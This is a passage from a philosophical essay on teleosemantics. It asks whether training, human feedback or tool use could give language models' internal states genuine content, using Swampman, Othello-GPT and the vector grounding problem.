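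Nicholas Shea (2018) developed a third version, in which learning can take the place of natural selection. He starts from what he calls task functions, outcomes that a system produces reliably in a range of conditions and that some process has stabilised. The process may be natural selection, as with the dances honeybees use to direct one another to nectar. It may also be learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Shea argues that task functions determine which behaviour counts as successful, and that correct representation explains why the behaviour succeeds.

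### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks off and talks about philosophy as Davidson would, and not even Davidson's family can tell the difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a theory that bases meaning on history, he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this absurd. In an informal survey described in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, it was the most important reason philosophers gave for rejecting teleosemantics.

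Some of Swampman's thoughts would be defective on any theory. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, because he wasn't there. Fred Dretske, another teleosemanticist, tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman's other thoughts have meaning. He imagined a second freak storm that assembles a copy of his old car in a junkyard, perfect except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move with the fuel. Dretske argues that we would be wrong to call the gauge broken, though we want to, because nothing ever gave it the function of measuring fuel. Perhaps we are equally wrong to call Swampman's thoughts true or false.

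The comparison is weaker if Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that looks like a thought about something. Dretske answered that consciousness depends on history too, which is a lot to accept to save the theory.

Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. A liquid could look and taste exactly like water and still not be water if it had a different chemical make-up. They argue that science must likewise discover what representation is, and that it may turn out to depend partly on history, as species membership does. This is a good reply if explanations in biology and psychology need the history. The philosopher Rosa Cao describes a reason for doubt. Psychologists and neuroscientists freely attribute representations to the systems they study, and a definition based on how a system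 came to be fits badly with this practice.

Shea's version makes the result easier to accept. He agrees that Swampman represents nothing at the moment of his creation. But Swampman will soon start to act, get feedback and adjust, and his internal states can then acquire content even though he has no ancestors.

By a similar fluke, a network's random starting weights could be identical to those of a trained chatbot. The accidental chatbot would give the same answers as the trained one, but on a historical theory its states would not at first be about anything. Ordinary copies of a chatbot don't raise this problem, because their weights come from the original's training.

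### Training as a kind of selection

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for mental representation. One is that representations must come from a selective process like evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process.

Training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters to teleosemantics. Toads have a brain state because it helped earlier toads, and a trained network has a pattern of weights because similar patterns improved its earlier predictions. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network rather than choosing among competing ones, but teleosemanticists had broadened the idea of selection long before language models. Dretske relied on conditioning, in which an animal learns from the results of its behaviour. Others count any process that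 keeps some variants and drops others as selection, even if nothing reproduces.

A critic might say that because engineers choose the training objective, any resulting meaning is borrowed from them. Teleosemanticists do insist that the selecting process must not depend on anyone's thoughts, since they want to explain where meaning comes from. But breeders choose which sheepdogs have puppies, and we don't conclude that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep gets its meaning from the breeder. Engineers similarly choose the objective, usually without knowing which internal states will help meet it.

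Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use an invented example to ask what training contributes to meaning. A bank's neural network, SmartCredit, gives a customer, Lucie, a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes 550 a judgement about her creditworthiness, since the network does nothing but arithmetic. Part of the bank's answer is that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. With different training data, the same starting program might have rated people's political views instead. Cappelen and Dever propose explaining how such a system attributes a property to someone by what its states are for.

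However, the training history allows a second interpretation of Lucie's score. SmartCredit did well in training when its scores matched the assessors' scores, so 550 might mean only that an assessor would have given her 550. If the assessors were prejudiced against people like Lucie, the score is false on the first interpretation but true on the second, because it matches what a prejudiced assessor would have given her.

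### The vector grounding problem

Language models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find each word defined by more Chinese words, and would never learn what things the words refer to. Similarly, a language model works with vectors (lists of numbers) that seem to be connected only to other vectors. The vector grounding problem is to explain how any of them could be about something outside the model. This is narrower than the problem raised by the octopus on the cable, because the paper leaves aside whether the model understands anything or intends to communicate.

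They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding", such as links between words and sensations, or between words and a store of facts. Only one of these, which they call referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it is about. The others connect it to further representations, whose meaning also needs explaining. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the problem is still unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

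A model's internal states don't refer to something just because they share its structure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that the internal states of Llama-2 models encode places and times in an orderly way, but cautions that such a mapping doesn't prove that the model represents them, because it is too easy to find some mapping between any two complicated things. Landau and Keren (2026) make the same objection to the Platonic representation hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Even if two networks group the same pictures together, their agreement doesn't establish what either network's states are about, or when they would be mistaken.

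Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore also look for a causal connection with the world and a history that supplies a function. They think language models easily have the causal connection. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, whose use of it traces back to someone who had been near it. Training text connects language models to the world in the same sort of way.

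The second is harder because a pretrained model's immediate function is to predict what a writer wrote, whether or not the writer was right. If most texts repeat a popular myth, the best prediction is the myth.

### One disc on an Othello board

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example of a network with representations is Othello-GPT, the small network that learned the board game from lists of moves. It keeps an internal record of the board and uses that record to choose moves. But we can still ask whether the states that make up this record are about discs or about text.

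Suppose two people play on a real board. On the third move, one of them puts a disc on C3, but the scorekeeper writes C5, which would also have been legal. The network processes the scorekeeper's list and enters the state that normally occurs when there is a disc on C5, even though C5 is empty.

- **If the state is about text**, its function is to keep track of what the list implies so that the network can predict the rest of the list. The list does contain C5, so the state is correct.
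- **If the state is about the game**, its function is to keep track of the board. There is no disc on C5, so the state is false.

The way the network was scored supports the first reading. Training compared its predictions with the next move on the list, never with a board. If scorekeepers often made the same mistake, training would have favoured a network that predicted it.

But the toad shows that this argument is incomplete. Natural selection favors toads that leave more surviving offspring, yet nobody thinks that the toad's state is about offspring. It is about prey, because catching prey is how toads came to have offspring. Similarly, keeping track of the board position may be how Othello-GPT came to predict the list of moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar suggestion, which they call speculative. They distinguish a network's immediate function from the further functions it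 may acquire in carrying out the immediate one, and think that predicting legal moves in the game could be one of these further functions.

It is also easier to defend for Othello than for most subjects. An accurate list of moves determines the whole position on the board, so a network that predicts such lists well has to do something equivalent to following the game. No collection of sentences about bears determines the facts about bears in this way, and a model can often predict what people will write about bears without distinguishing true statements from mistaken ones.

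### Whether feedback supplies the missing link

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training on human feedback connects a model's function to the world. The people who compare a model's answers typically judge them partly on truthfulness, so answers that repeat the popular myth now lose, however common the myth is in the training text. The model therefore acquires the function of producing true statements, and it fails at its own task when it produces a false one. It can have this function without succeeding often. Prey animals frequently react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack, but their alarm states still represent predators.

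In the Othello example, we could train the network to report the position by having someone who can see the real board mark its answers. The network would then have the function of describing the board, and its report of a disc on C5 would be a mistake by that standard.

The weakness is that human raters reward answers they believe, so the model may acquire only the function of saying what raters will accept, just as SmartCredit may only predict what an assessor would write. This problem is less serious if raters check answers against reliable sources. The truth of an answer is then part of the reason it is rewarded, and it is reasonable to say that training selected for truth. If raters go by what sounds right, training may have selected for plausibility.

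Some newer training methods depend less on people's opinions. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since their 2023 paper, models have become more multimodal and more often work with tools. When developers train a model to repair software and reward it only if the repaired program runs, the reward depends on what the program does. Such training seems a better source of functions that concern something beyond text, although at first those functions would concern computers more than things like bears.

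Images and bodies matter less to meaning than is commonly assumed. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, connects words with images, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that its training did not give it the function of getting the world right. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot handles real apples, but the language model was not trained on whether the robot succeeded, so they conclude that the robot's body does nothing to ground the model's words. A text-only model with the right feedback could be better grounded than either, so a machine may not need senses or a body for its words to mean something.

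Coelho Mollo and Millière don't conclude that such a model understands what it says. Representing something doesn't require understanding it. For example, some neurons in the visual part of the brain represent edges without understanding them.

### The presupposition objection

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics does not explain how a physical system first came to use its states to guide what it does. Selection can explain why a state is about prey once an animal already uses its states in this way. Explaining the first such use by selection for states that guide behaviour would assume that such states already existed, like explaining the first thing that copied itself by describing how genes are copied. Wu finds the same gap in four other theories of the mind, including enactivism, which links minds with the way organisms keep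 themselves alive.

The objection is relevant to language models because Wu distinguishes representations from statistical encodings, which are states that compress the regularities in some data. Training produces encodings, but for Wu a representation must also stand for something in particular, affect what the system does because of what it stands for, and be capable of being wrong by the system's own standard. A system with representations should handle cases where the facts differ from the usual patterns of text, and Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models often failed to. The cipher experiments described earlier found the same weakness in GPT-4, and that later training reduced it. Wu acknowledges that evidence of this kind can't prove that language models have no representations.

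A teleosemanticist could answer that the first use of a state needs no special explanation. A chemical change in an early cell happened to make the cell move, the movement happened to take it towards food, and its descendants inherited the arrangement. This explanation doesn't require representation until selection has acted. The case is even clearer in neural networks, because researchers can save the weights at every stage of training and find out when later layers begin to depend on a pattern in earlier ones.

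Wu replies that a physical history of this kind still doesn't explain why the states count as representations. It is fair to ask for that explanation if representing is more than having a selected use. Teleosemanticists deny that it is, just as a chemist denies that being water is more than being H₂O. So the objection is effective against someone who already doubts the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is circular. It also applies to toads and people as much as to machines, so it gives no reason to think that evolution can produce representations while training can't.

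### Evolution or learning

Few teleosemanticists think that the history has to be biological evolution, and their reason concerns human thought rather than machines. Natural selection might explain how a toad represents its prey, but no human ancestor left more children by thinking about quarks or democracy. If functions came only from natural selection, teleosemantics couldn't explain most of what people think about. Teleosemanticists therefore also appeal to learning, or to the spread of ideas through a culture. Millikan argues that natural selection gave us general mechanisms for learning to recognise things such as faces, and that these can acquire more specific functions, such as recognising one particular person. Her account keeps a link with evolution, but Shea's version of teleosemantics doesn't need one.

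The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that none of these philosophers has a complete account of how people think about quarks. Teleosemantics works best for simple perception and is least developed for abstract language, which is most of what a chatbot produces. Still, a teleosemanticist can say that a chatbot means something by "bear" only if some process, possibly training, shaped its internal states because they kept track of bears, and not only because they helped it predict what people write about bears.
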